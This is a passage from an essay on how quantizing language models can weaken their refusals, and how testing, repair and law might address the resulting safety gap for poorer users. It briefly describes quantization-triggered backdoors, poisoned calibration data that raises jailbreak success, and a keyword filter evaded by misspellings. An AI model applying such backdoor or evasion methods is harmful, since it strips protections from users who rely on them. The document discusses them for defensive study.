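With one good graphics card, a tester can check in about a day whether a compressed model has lost safeguards, and can sometimes restore them in an hour or two. Much of the loss from rounding is therefore avoidable. It is less clear who should do this work. Several companies and volunteers may handle a model between its developer and its user, and current laws require little of most of them.

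### Comparing a build with its original

A safety score for a build means little without the score of its full-precision original. The tester should send the same prompts to both and count how many verdicts change in each direction. Testing an 8-bit build as well shows how much verdicts ordinarily vary, as in Kaya's study. Kaya proposes this design for comparing a model with any variant, so it would also suit a pruned copy or an update.

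Small tests can easily miss a real drop in the refusal rate. If 8% of verdicts change, which is within the range Kaya found for 8-bit builds, a test of 100 prompts would have about eight changed verdicts. If each were equally likely to go either way, chance alone could move the refusal rate by about 5.5 percentage points (1.96 × √8 ÷ 100, a 95% range). With 500 prompts, that falls to 2.5 points (1.96 × √40 ÷ 500). Twenty prompts typed in by hand might reveal a collapse in refusals, but not a 5-point drop.

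Both versions should also run in the same software. Ferrara found that one 2.8-bit build endorsed stereotypes 3.5 points more often than its original, counting only the answers that did more than repeat the prompt. The gap shrank to 2.3 points when Ferrara reran the build in the same version of llama.cpp as the original.

Testing only the original model can also miss deliberate sabotage. Kaya cites 2024 work by Egashira and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can design a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave once someone rounds its weights.

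### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar found that builds that refused less often also gave longer refusals with more varied openings. The Refusal Template Stability Index scores this drift in wording to help developers decide which builds need a full safety test.

The index compares a build with its original on four measures:

1. the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
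2. the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
3. how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
4. the average length of a refusal

Kadadekar rescales the change in each measure so that the smallest change in the study counts as 0 and the largest as 1. The index is a weighted sum of the four results, with more weight on the measures that tracked the loss of refusals most closely. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk.

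For example, an original model might open 80% of its refusals with "I can't help with that", while its build does so in only 50%. If the changes in the study ranged from 0 to 60 percentage points, this 30-point drop counts as 0.5. With a weight of 0.2, it adds 0.10 to the index, which is enough to send the build for testing.

The index rated 23 of the 45 builds low-risk. The other 22 included all ten builds that had lost many refusals but kept all or nearly all of their quality. The best single measure flagged nine of those ten. Measurements of the models' internal signals barely distinguished the dangerous builds from the others.

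Kadadekar chose the measures, weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds, so the perfect result partly reflects fitting them to known answers. The result held when Kadadekar left out each build in turn and recalculated the weights from the other 44, but the measures and cutoff stayed the same. There were also only ten dangerous builds, so even if they were a fair sample, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%.

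The scaling is another weakness. If someone added a build with a 100-point change to the example above, the 30-point drop would count as only 0.3 and add 0.06 to the index. The build with the 30-point drop might then pass as low risk, although it had not changed. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index for any new set of models and software, and does not treat a low score as proof of safety.

A developer still has to run harmful prompts through both versions to get the refusals, so the index probably saves more work in judging answers than in producing them. It is easier to follow Kadadekar's broader advice to test safety alongside quality, rather than only when quality looks suspicious.

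### Open-ended answers in the users' languages

Refusal tests use short exchanges, so they miss much of what people use a model for. Ferrara's rule for open-ended answers fails a build if its rate of endorsing stereotypes rises by at least 3 points, or if its rate of challenging, correcting or declining them falls by at least 3 points among the answers that continue the text. Either change must be statistically clear. Every build with at least 4 bits per weight that went through the full procedure passed. The three with the fewest bits failed, and the 2.8-bit build was borderline.

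An AI judge can mislabel answers in such a test. Before Ferrara added a rule for answers that only repeat the prompt, Claude labelled 134 of them as endorsements and Gemini labelled none. A human annotator checked 80 English answers. After adjustment for how Ferrara picked them, the human found endorsements in 14.8% of answers, Claude in 14.1% and Gemini in 21.2%. Someone testing a model in Hausa or Somali can't assume that either judge is as accurate as it is in English, and needs a native speaker to check a sample.

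A company can afford the computing. Ferrara's open-ended tests took 361 hours on a data-centre graphics card for 15 versions of models with 27 to 31 billion weights, or about 24 hours per version. The shorter checks took 26 hours in all. Testing a phone-sized model takes much less computing. Paying people to write and check questions in each language may well cost more than the computing. A benchmark of stereotypes can't replace their work because it doesn't cover medical questions such as those about headaches in pregnancy.

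### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

If a build fails a safety test, the easiest remedy may be to use a different build. In Kadadekar's study, Q4_K_M builds mostly kept the refusals that AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same models lost. If no ready-made build passes, a developer can change the rounding method.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* proposes leaving some weights unrounded. The method chooses them in four steps:

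1. Give the full-precision model 128 sentences, each with a stereotyped ending and an opposite one. The fairness loss is the gap between how badly the model predicts the two endings. For every weight, calculate the gradient, meaning how fast this loss changes as the weight changes, then square it and average over the sentences.
2. Do the same with a safety loss, based on 128 examples from a collection of harmful requests.
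3. Subtract the weight's sensitivity on ordinary text from each result, so that weights which matter for everything don't crowd out the rest.
4. Add the two results, rank all the weights, leave the top share at 16 bits and round the others to 4.

Squaring the gradients keeps them from canceling out when a weight raises the loss on one example and lowers it on another. Gradients of 0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, but their squares average to 0.09. Subtracting the scores on ordinary text also affects which weights are likely to lose precision. A weight that scores 0.05 for fairness and 0.04 for safety, but 0.01 and 0.02 on ordinary text, ends up at 0.06. A weight that scores 0.06 for both fairness and safety, but 0.09 and 0.08 on ordinary text, ends up at −0.05 and is more likely to lose precision.

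In the main experiments, Al Hakim and colleagues kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4. That averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, almost three times as much memory as plain 4-bit rounding. They also tried keeping 40% and 20% at 16 bits on Llama-3.1-8B. The sizes below don't include the quantization scales or the record of which weights are protected.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Average bits | Size | Harmful answers | Safety questions right |
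|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 GB | 6.1% | 76.5% |
| 60% protected | 11.2 | 11.2 GB | 4.3% | 75.7% |
| 40% protected | 8.8 | 8.8 GB | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| 8-bit (LLM.int8()) | 8 | 8 GB | 5.6% | 76.0% |
| 20% protected | 6.4 | 6.4 GB | 4.8% | 73.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 4 GB | 6.0% | 75.9% |

AWQ did almost no damage on these English tests, so there was little to repair. An ordinary 8-bit build takes less memory than the 60% or 40% protected version and stays close to the original. Only the 20% protected version is smaller than the 8-bit build. It gave fewer harmful answers than plain AWQ but got fewer safety questions right.

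The gains were larger in other languages. With 60% of the weights protected, Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe answers rose from 77.6% with plain AWQ to 89.1% in Arabic, and from 80.2% to 90.1% in Korean. The original model scored only about 81% in both languages. Llama's share in Korean rose from 9.6% to 66.1%, compared with 15.2% for the original.

Bringing weights closer to their original values doesn't explain a result so far above the original model's. The remaining rounding may have made Llama more inclined to refuse, or its Korean more intelligible. A test of harmless Korean requests would help distinguish these explanations. Llama's English answers did not become less useful on a general test.

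Al Hakim and colleagues also reversed the score, so that it protected the weights that mattered least for fairness. The result was less fair than plain AWQ, which is good evidence that the choice of weights matters and not just their number. It is less certain which score chooses best. Their score did better than the one used in Q-resafe on one of two tests of harmful answers and worse on the other, whatever share of weights they kept.

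### Repairing a model after rounding or retraining

A repair that keeps every weight at 4 bits is more useful to someone with a cheap phone. Chen and colleagues developed one, Q-resafe, which retrains the rounded model. The original and rounded models each reply to every prompt, and training then shifts the rounded model towards the original's reply and away from its own.

Q-resafe changes only the weights that seem most important for safety, and reselects them during training. It measures a weight's importance by its size times its gradient. It saves the changes in the same low-bit format, so the file doesn't grow.

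Attacks on one 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B succeeded 42.2% of the time before repair. Updating 60% of the weights reduced this to 1.8% and took 1.2 hours on a graphics card. Updating 20% took half an hour but reduced the rate only to 13.9%. At 2 bits per weight, attacks still succeeded 12.4% of the time after repair.

Selecting weights mostly saves time. In a comparison on another 4-bit version, ordinary training on the same kind of paired replies also brought the rate down to 2.4%, but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2. Both times are short compared with training a model from scratch.

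This is less convincing for today's models, because Chen and colleagues tested only two old ones. Much of the damage may also have come from training during quantization rather than from rounding, since the 42.2% matches the result of a method that does both. The repair assumes that the original model's reply is better, so if the original answers a harmful request, the rounded model learns to answer it too. The two usefulness tests were general and did not check whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests.

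App developers often retrain an open-weight model on their own examples, which can weaken its refusals, and then compress it. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the compression step to repair that damage. The method first finds, in each layer of the original model, a boundary between the internal signals for harmful and harmless requests. When it quantizes the retrained model, it chooses rounding settings to move signals for harmful requests back to their side of the boundary and keep signals for harmless ones where they are.

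When a tenth of the retraining examples were harmful, Llama-2-7B's harmful score rose to 44.2%, and Q-realign reduced it to 8.7%. Gemma2-9B's score fell from 67.1% to 4.0%, but its accuracy on general knowledge questions dropped by 2.3 points. Repairing a 7-billion-weight model took about 40 minutes on a high-end gaming card and used only 7 GB of its memory.

The repair would help an honest developer less, because with no harmful examples in the retraining data, Llama-2-7B's score was only 3.1% before the repair and 0.8% after it. Tan and colleagues also used 8 bits per weight by default, so the repaired model takes about 7 GB, which is too much for most phones.

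### Safeguards that run on the device

An app can also protect its users without changing the model. *Aletheia* (2026) describes an offline assistant for clinicians, built on a model with 3 billion weights. Its developers worried that the model would give a wrong antibiotic dose for a newborn, so they wrote a program that checks the clinician's text before the model runs and refuses requests for drug doses and prescriptions.

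The program looks for a sign of a request together with a sign of a hazard, because a drug name and a dose could also appear in a harmless note about what a patient has already received. It handled all 21 test cases correctly, refusing nine and allowing twelve. Its true error rate could still be as high as 13%, since a program with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting all 21 right (0.87²¹).

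Such a program works the same way whichever model the app uses, so rounding can't damage it. But it recognises only the words on its list. A clinician who misspells them or writes in another language may get past it, and one it stops is left without an answer if they have no other reference for the dose. It also can't judge whether a long conversation is turning into a crisis.

A small safety classifier could handle more varied wording, but one with a billion weights at 4.5 bits each would add about a third to the peak memory use of HelpMum's app. It would also need to be trained in the users' languages and tested after compression. Having the main model check its own answers avoids the extra memory use, but this helped little with the first-aid assistant that Salvi and colleagues built.

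### Who can test and repair a build

Users can get copies of the same model from several sources. Hua and colleagues tested an AWQ build of Llama-3.1-8B from one Hugging Face account, a GPTQ build from another, and three more builds from a third. Meta, the model's developer, supplied only the original.

The developer knows the most about the model, including which requests it should refuse and how it scored before release. The developer can publish its own low-bit builds, test them, and release the prompts and results so that others can repeat the tests. It can't control what others do with the weights afterwards.

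Whoever makes a build chooses the method, the number of bits and the sample text used during rounding, and can accidentally do great damage to the model's safety. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ten harmful examples in the sample text raised the success rate of attacks on one 4-bit Llama-2-7B from 42.3% to 85.3%. A volunteer who can compare a build with its original in English may be unable to do so in Korean.

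A company such as Hugging Face can see which builds people download from its site and decides what each page displays. It can't test every build. At one hour each, the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models alone would take a single graphics card more than three years. But downloads are probably concentrated on a few builds, so testing those would cover many users with a modest amount of computing time. The company doesn't know whether a build will be used in a game or a clinic.

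A phone maker has the easiest task. It installs one build on hardware it knows, can update that build, and has the money to test it in every language it sells the phone in.

The app's developer knows who the users are and what they ask, and chooses which build of the model they run. HelpMum's clinicians could rate answers about pregnancy because they knew what the app was for, which nobody at Google or Hugging Face would have known. But small teams may not be able to afford to test several builds in several languages and then repair the one they use. If the app runs offline, they may never hear about its failures.

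It therefore makes sense to share the work. The model's developer should test and repair a few official builds once for everybody, because it can do so at the lowest cost per user, and app developers should test the finished product on their own users' questions. Whether any of them owes this to poorer users is a question of fairness.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act can leave small models outside its most demanding duties, which apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Gomes explains that the Act presumes such risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that the European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 calculations per weight for every token of text. A model with 3 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take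 about 6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²³ calculations, which is above the lower threshold but far below the higher one.

Under the same guidelines, people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Rounding needs very little computing. Even the 1.2 hours of retraining in Q-resafe come to about 10¹⁸ calculations on a fast card, less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing used to train the model in the example. A volunteer who makes a 4-bit build is therefore probably not its provider, and the original developer may have evaluated only the full-precision version. Gomes raises this gap out of concern about people who remove safeguards on purpose, but it also exists when people damage them by accident.

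Other European rules apply to the finished product. A medical app may be subject to duties because of what it does, whatever model it contains. Gomes adds that businesses deploying a modified model can be liable for harm it causes under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. But liability arises only after the harm, and a woman in Nigeria using a Nigerian app would rarely benefit from either law.

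California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is narrower. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. These developers must publish a report before they release a new or substantially modified model of this kind. Phone-sized models normally fall far below the threshold, and a volunteer who only rounds someone else's model has not trained one.

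Responsibility is easier to assign for free hosted models, because one company trains and runs the model. OpenAI is responsible for GPT-6 Luna whether or not it compresses the model on its servers. SB 53 may cover Luna, depending on how much computing power went into it, but an evaluation of catastrophic risk would not measure how well Luna answers a pregnant woman's questions.

### Naming the version tested

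In a 2026 essay, Ferrara proposes that every evaluation used for regulation state the precision and configuration of the model tested and include open-ended answers in more than one language. Otherwise a certificate may describe a version that nobody uses. Ferrara advises against requiring a particular remedy, because reasoning before answering, for example, works for Qwen but may barely help Gemma.

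A build's name is not enough to identify its configuration. The "3-bit" builds measured in the QuantiBias paper stored up to 44% more bits per weight than their names indicate, so they were less compressed than labelled. Ferrara had written in an earlier essay that such labels understate compression. The statement should therefore give the measured bits per weight, the compression method and the software version. It should also give the precision of the calculations, because a server can run the same file with 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

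Requiring volunteers to test their builds could backfire. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering an alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services, or providers outside the rules. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, for example, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. That survey concerns bans at work, and a duty to test is much milder than a ban. But a volunteer who makes twenty builds in a weekend would probably stop if each one required a day of testing, and some of those builds may be the only ones that fit on an old laptop.

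Gomes's solution relies on chips that can verify what runs on them, which old phones don't have. It is meant to address misuse and would do little for the safety of the person asking.

A duty to disclose would avoid most of this burden. A volunteer can state the method, the measured bits and the words "not tested for safety" in a few minutes, and a site can display them next to the download button. Companies that earn money from a build could be required to test it. But a warning helps only people who can switch to something better, so disclosure would do the most good if developers or sites also tested at least one build small enough for a cheap phone.

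## Whether the inequality is unfair

Part of the inequality is avoidable, since developers can cheaply repair some compressed models. Premise 4 also requires the inequality to be unjustified. The case that it is unjustified is strong when someone could cheaply make a poorer person's model safer without taking it away, but weak when her only alternative is having no model.

### Four comparisons

Suppose the pregnant woman with the offline app asks 100 serious health questions over several years. The table uses invented numbers to show how often she would end up with good advice.

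| What she relies on | Good advice, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No AI, only relatives and neighbours | 60 |
| The 4-bit model on her phone | 90 |
| The full-precision original | 91 |
| A minimum standard set by midwives | 92 |
| A paid assistant | 95 |

She gets 5 fewer good answers than a subscriber does, but 30 more than she would without the app. So a critic who calls the app second-rate and a developer who calls it a great help can both be right.

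Comparing her build with the original model is one way to show what she lost through the rounding. The choice of comparison matters when someone wants to hold the build's maker responsible. The original probably wouldn't fit on her phone, so a fairer test of the maker's work would be to compare her build with another of about the same size.

A minimum standard doesn't depend on what anyone else has. In this example the app falls short of it by two answers, but a regulator who banned the app for that reason would leave her with 60 good answers instead of 90. The standard is more useful here as a target for the developer. A ban makes more sense for questions where a wrong answer is worse than none, such as what dose of a drug to give a newborn.

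The comparison with the paid model is more relevant for someone with a free ChatGPT account, because the cost to OpenAI, rather than her phone's memory, keeps her from getting the same model as a subscriber.

### Equality, priority and sufficiency

Philosophers disagree about whether the gap between 90 and 95 matters in itself. In his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Derek Parfit distinguishes the idea that equality is valuable from the idea that people who are badly off should come first. People often confuse the two.

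Egalitarians value equality for different reasons. Telic egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. They would regret the gap even if the subscriber lived in London, the other woman lived in rural Nigeria, and neither knew the other existed. Deontic egalitarians object only if someone has acted unjustly. They see no injustice in a gap that nobody could have changed, so they can accept premise 4 only if the gap is avoidable.

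On Parfit's Priority View, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares them to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe because the air is thin and would struggle just as much if nobody lived in the valley. On this view, the woman with the phone would have just as strong a claim to better advice if paid assistants did not exist.

Harry Frankfurt argued instead, in his 1987 article "Equality as a Moral Ideal", that what matters is that everyone has enough. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that "enough" is a standard of reasonable contentment, which varies with a person's aims and circumstances but not with what others have. Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units exist. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, but eight could survive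 if they got five units each.

Suppose a company can afford only one of two improvements, each of which would help the same number of people. It can increase the number of good answers subscribers get from 95 to 99, or the number phone users get from 90 to 92. Assume, as Parfit does in his examples, that each extra unit is an equal benefit whoever gets it.

Someone who only added up the benefits would help the subscribers, because they would benefit by four answers and the phone users by two. An egalitarian has a reason to help the phone users, since that narrows the gap to 3 answers instead of widening it to 9. A believer in the Priority View would also help them if a benefit to a phone user counted more than twice as much as the same benefit to a subscriber. Parfit offers no formula for this weight and leaves it to judgement. For a follower of Frankfurt, the answer depends on the minimum.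 If it is 92, the phone users come first, but if it is 88, both groups already meet it and the gap gives no reason to favour either.

The Priority View also applies beyond AI. In one version that Parfit describes, priority goes to people whose lives as a whole are worse. A rich hiker who uses the offline app would then have a weaker claim than the pregnant woman, even though they have the same model on their phones. If the money for a better model would help her more in a clinic's budget, it should go to the clinic.

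Sufficiency seems to suit safety better than it suits income, because governments already set minimum standards for many dangerous products. Its weak point is the threshold. If 92 good answers are enough, a woman with 91 has a claim to one more and a woman with 92 has none, though one more could save either woman's life. The 2016 article also finds critical problems in Frankfurt's original arguments.

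### Making the paid model worse

A company could remove the gap by making the paid assistant worse, so that it gives 90 good answers instead of 95. The woman with the phone would gain nothing, and the subscriber would get five more bad answers. If inequality is bad in itself, this change is an improvement in at least one respect, and many people find that conclusion absurd. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection.

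Most egalitarians would still oppose the change, because they care about people's welfare as well as equality. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, but he doesn't want to blind anybody. Parfit (2012) replied that opposing the change overall is not enough of a defence, since a moral theory can also be implausible about which facts make an outcome better. In the earlier lecture, he had thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

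The Priority View avoids the levelling-down problem, because levelling down benefits nobody. Deontic egalitarians can avoid it too, by holding that people who are worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down to theirs.

OpenAI closed one gap in September 2026 by improving its smaller model, Luna, until it matched Sol on professional medical questions. Lowering Sol's performance to Luna's earlier level would also have closed the gap, so a fairness rule that measures only the gap would treat the two outcomes alike.

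Developers do use rules of that kind. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises methods that make an AI system's results more equal by making them worse for some groups without helping the worst off. It recommends levelling up, for example by designing a system to flag more people from disadvantaged groups for cancer screening. That produces more false alarms, so the proposal includes money for following them up. An offline app has no staff to follow up false alarms, and if its developer makes it send more women to hospital, those sent unnecessarily pay their own bus fare.

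Some policies that look like levelling down help the people at the bottom. In *Market Failure, Common Interests, and the Titanic Puzzle*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff imagines a captain who steers a riskier course because he is sure of a place in a lifeboat. Poor passengers could then be safer on a ship with no lifeboats than on one with lifeboats for a few. Similarly, if an AI company's managers and richest customers had to use the free model, they would have a reason to get its faults fixed. Free users would gain, so Parfit's objection doesn't apply. But the company might neglect the shared model if its customers could switch to a competitor.

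### Whether price should affect safety

Few people mind if subscribers get longer conversations or faster image generation, but unequal safety can seem different. Wolff begins with a remark by the economist Thomas Schelling that the Titanic had enough lifeboats for first class, while "steerage was expected to go down with the ship". Many people who would accept a better restaurant for first-class passengers would not accept unequal access to lifeboats.

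Wolff nevertheless doubts that everyone must have equal safety. Drivers can already pay more for tyres that grip better. If the law made everyone buy the best tyres, poor drivers would have to buy safety with money they might prefer to spend on something else. An equal standard can therefore leave them worse off unless somebody subsidises it.

He suggests that markets serve poor people well when they make many small purchases, can recover from mistakes, and can learn from experience and switch to another seller. But a passenger buying a ticket for a voyage makes one decision, the shipping company still controls her safety after she has paid, and she may not get a second chance.

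Unequal quality in AI assistants is easier to justify for some questions than for others. Someone who gets a bad recipe will notice and can try another app. If an assistant tells a pregnant woman that her headache and swollen hands are harmless, she may discover the mistake too late. Its provider can also replace the model after she has learned to trust it. This is a reason to let price determine the speed and length of answers but not the quality of advice about emergencies or suicide.

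A developer can't completely separate safety from a model's general ability, because good medical advice depends partly on that ability. But a provider could send free users' urgent health questions to its best model and their other questions to a cheaper one. Users of a hosted assistant could then be equally safe in emergencies without getting equal service in everything else.

Schelling himself concluded that people who can't afford a safe ship should be allowed to travel on a cheaper one without lifeboats, but that passengers with and without lifeboats should not be put on the same ship. On that principle, a gap between ChatGPT's free and paid models is more objectionable than a gap between ChatGPT and an offline app, even if the offline app is much less safe. This makes sense if fairness concerns how an organisation treats the people it serves, but it leaves the woman with the offline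 app no safer.

### Cars with weaker crash protection

Cars are a documented case of safety varying between richer and poorer markets. In 2020 Global NCAP, a British charity's crash-testing programme, crashed a new Nissan pickup sold in Africa into a second-hand Nissan pickup made in Europe in 2015. Measurements from the dummies indicated that the driver of the African pickup would probably have died, while the driver of the European one would probably have walked away. Unlike the European pickup, the African one lacked electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids.

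The difference has not disappeared. Global NCAP's *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa* reports that the Grand i10 sold in South Africa earned no stars for adult protection. Stability control was not standard, and the car had no side or head airbags. Cokayne's *SA regulators permitting sale of vehicles with lower safety standards* includes Hyundai's reply that the car meets all 53 of the country's legal requirements. Bobby Ramagwede, who runs South Africa's Automobile Association, told Cokayne that manufacturers will meet only the legal minimum until the law changes, and that different standards imply that some lives are worth more than others.

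Carmakers could avoid much of the gap. The Automobile Association's *Low star ratings continue for Sonet and Jolion in SaferCarsForAfrica test* quotes an estimate that most of the missing features would add little to a car's price. Global NCAP's *Nissan Magnite improves from 2 to 5 stars with six airbags* describes a car that gained three stars for adult protection after Nissan improved its standard equipment, which had included only two airbags.

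A developer that compresses a model and skips the safety tests resembles a car manufacturer that leaves out an airbag. Both can often say they have broken no law. The developer's excuse about cost is weaker, because it can fix the compressed model once and copy it for free, while the manufacturer has to buy airbags for every car.

The comparison with cars fails for models that are unsafe because they are small. A car with more airbags can still use the same roads, but a large model doesn't fit on a phone with 4 GB of memory. Intentions may also differ, because a manufacturer knows that it has left out an airbag and roughly what the airbag would do, whereas a volunteer who rounds a model's weights may not know whether its refusals have changed. Some rounded models refuse more than before.

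The evidence about car safety is also much better than the evidence about AI models. A crash test measures injuries to the people in the car, while most refusal tests count answers that would help someone hurt others. To get comparable evidence about AI models, researchers would have to follow real users of a cheap and an expensive model and compare what happened to them.

### Defences of the gap

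Developers of free and offline models can argue that some access is better than none. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, point out that AI tools may provide services such as medical advice to people who can't otherwise get them because of cost, distance or lack of transport. The 30 extra good answers in the invented example represent this benefit.

But the defence covers only the comparison with having no AI. If the developer could have raised the number of good answers from 90 to 91 by choosing another build of the same size, those 30 answers don't justify choosing the worse build. The defence also holds only if the app doesn't replace something better. A woman who would have gone to a good clinic, but stays at home because the app reassures her, may be worse off than without it. Seger and colleagues themselves warn that wider access can do harm as well as good.

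Providers of hosted assistants can also argue that subscribers pay for the free service. If OpenAI gave everyone its best model, it might have to limit free accounts or close them. John Rawls argued that inequality is not unjust if it benefits the worst-off group, and Parfit reads this as an extreme form of the Priority View. Suppose subscribers get 95 good answers and free users get 90, but free users would get only 60 if the company offered a single, paid service. Rawls's principle would permit this inequality because it benefits the free users.

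This defence justifies only differences that make people subscribe. If customers pay for higher limits and better help with programming, a company can give free users equally careful answers about suicide without losing any revenue. OpenAI's two August models scored almost the same on self-harm, which suggests that a company can sell a better product whose responses to a crisis are no safer. ChatGPT subscriptions also don't pay for an independent offline app in Nigeria, so its developers can't use this defence.

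Privacy and control are better reasons to accept a weaker local model. A woman who fears that somebody might read her questions about an abortion may only be willing to ask a model that never sends them anywhere. Gomes makes a similar argument for countries, especially those in what Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the "Compute Desert", where no public cloud region offers AI chips. Gomes argues that cheap access to a foreign model doesn't solve their problem, because their data still goes abroad and they can't adapt the model to their own languages and laws.

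The woman who wants privacy weighs it against better advice for herself. When a health ministry chooses a local model to keep the country's data at home, any worse advice goes to patients who didn't make that choice. Neither privacy nor national control requires a careless build, because a tested build can run on the same phone and keep data just as private.

Developers may also say that nobody intended the gap. Parfit imagines people who are about to share out some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters the resources unequally. If equal shares were meant only to avoid favouritism, nobody needs to redistribute anything, because nobody showed any. If equal shares were the right result in themselves, there may still be a reason to correct the unequal distribution.

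Nobody intends the rounding errors from compression to harm poor users. But developers can test a build before release, and Kadadekar and others have shown that some AWQ and GPTQ builds lose a large share of their refusals. Anyone who releases an AWQ or GPTQ build untested is therefore accepting a known risk. They are at fault for the resulting harm, though less than if they had intended it.

### Whether users chose the weaker model

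Parfit observes that most egalitarians are not troubled by inequalities that people have chosen. How far this excuses the inequality in safety depends on what a user knows and can afford.

An accountant who could easily pay $20 a month may keep a free ChatGPT account because it does what he wants. Wolff imagines a Titanic on which passengers in every class could pay extra for better safety, and suggests we might not be troubled by a first-class passenger who declined. The accountant likewise has little to complain about, as long as he knows what he is giving up.

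A cleaner who would have to skip meals to pay for the same $20 subscription has not chosen the weaker model in any sense that excuses the gap. Wolff is unconvinced by the reply that poor people would buy more safety if they wanted it. Buying food or paying a bill feels more urgent than safety, even when safety matters more. Because $20 is a lot of money to her, her decision not to subscribe doesn't show that she cares little about good medical advice.

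A student may not know that subscribers get a different model, in which case she hasn't chosen the weaker one either, whether her family is rich or poor. If a notice appeared next to the answers, she would know, and she would then be in the same position as the accountant if she can afford to subscribe, or the cleaner if she can't.

What the provider knows also matters. Wolff notes that the Titanic's owners were as deluded about its safety as its passengers. The maker of an untested build may likewise know as little about its safety as its users do, although the maker could find out more easily. OpenAI has measured the differences between its models and published many of them in system cards, but a student with a free account is unlikely to read those. A company that knows about an important gap has a stronger duty to tell users about it in the product itself.

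### Discrimination and neglect

Harm that falls mostly on poorer people is not necessarily discrimination. In the ordinary sense, people discriminate when they treat someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. A subscription costs the same whatever the buyer's race. Wolff argues that when poor people can't buy something, this is a natural consequence of unequal incomes, not arbitrary discrimination. Someone who thinks richer people should never be able to buy what poorer people can't is objecting to unequal incomes.

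Many legal systems also recognise indirect discrimination, in which the same rule applies to everyone but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Laws commonly protect people from discrimination based on race, sex and disability, and less often poverty. A company that tests its compressed model only in English may be more likely to face this complaint than one that charges $20 a month, because language is closely tied to ethnicity and nationality. Wolff accepts that unequal access can mark people as inferior when it follows a social division with a history of discrimination.

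Most careless compression is better described as neglect than as unfairness, because the wrong doesn't depend on a comparison between rich and poor. A maker would be wrong to skip an easy test even if the faulty build reached only wealthy hobbyists. Poverty makes the wrong more serious, because a wealthy hobbyist who learns of the problem can switch to a paid assistant and a poor user can't afford to.

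Researchers may overlook such harm because they seldom study the people who use AI. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the papers on AI ethics. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, none named Black communities, and about 1% drew on studies of people.

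Part of this contrast follows from Silva's definitions, which limit safety to topics such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and classify most work on social bias as ethics. Papers may also discuss race in the main text without mentioning it in the abstract. Silva counted race, not income, so the figures are only indirect evidence that the field neglects poorer users.

Silva also cites studies which found that toxicity filters and safety training can harm minority users, particularly speakers of African American English. These studies were presented as ethics research, so a developer who follows only safety research could add a filter to protect users and never learn that it works badly for some of them.

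### When premise 4 holds

An unequal level of safety is unfair when four conditions hold:

1. A poorer user's model protects her less well than another that could run on her device or through her account.
2. Somebody could give her the better protection without ending the service or using money that would help her more in another way.
3. That person or company knows about the difference, or could discover it with a reasonable test.
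4. She did not knowingly accept the weaker model when she could afford a better one.

A telic egalitarian would regret the gap even if nobody could close it. A follower of Frankfurt would object only if the weaker model left the user without enough protection.

An app company would meet all four conditions if it sold poor customers a build that handled suicidal messages badly, even though a simple test would have led it to a better build that fits on the same phones. A developer whose small offline model lacks medical knowledge would not meet them if no better model fits on the phone and the user has no internet connection.

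The August gap between Luna and Sol on professional medical questions is harder to judge. OpenAI had measured the gap, and a midwife who couldn't afford a subscription had no choice about it. Whether it was unfair to her depends on how much it would have cost OpenAI to answer free users' medical questions with Sol, and whether it could have paid for that without cutting the free service she relied on.
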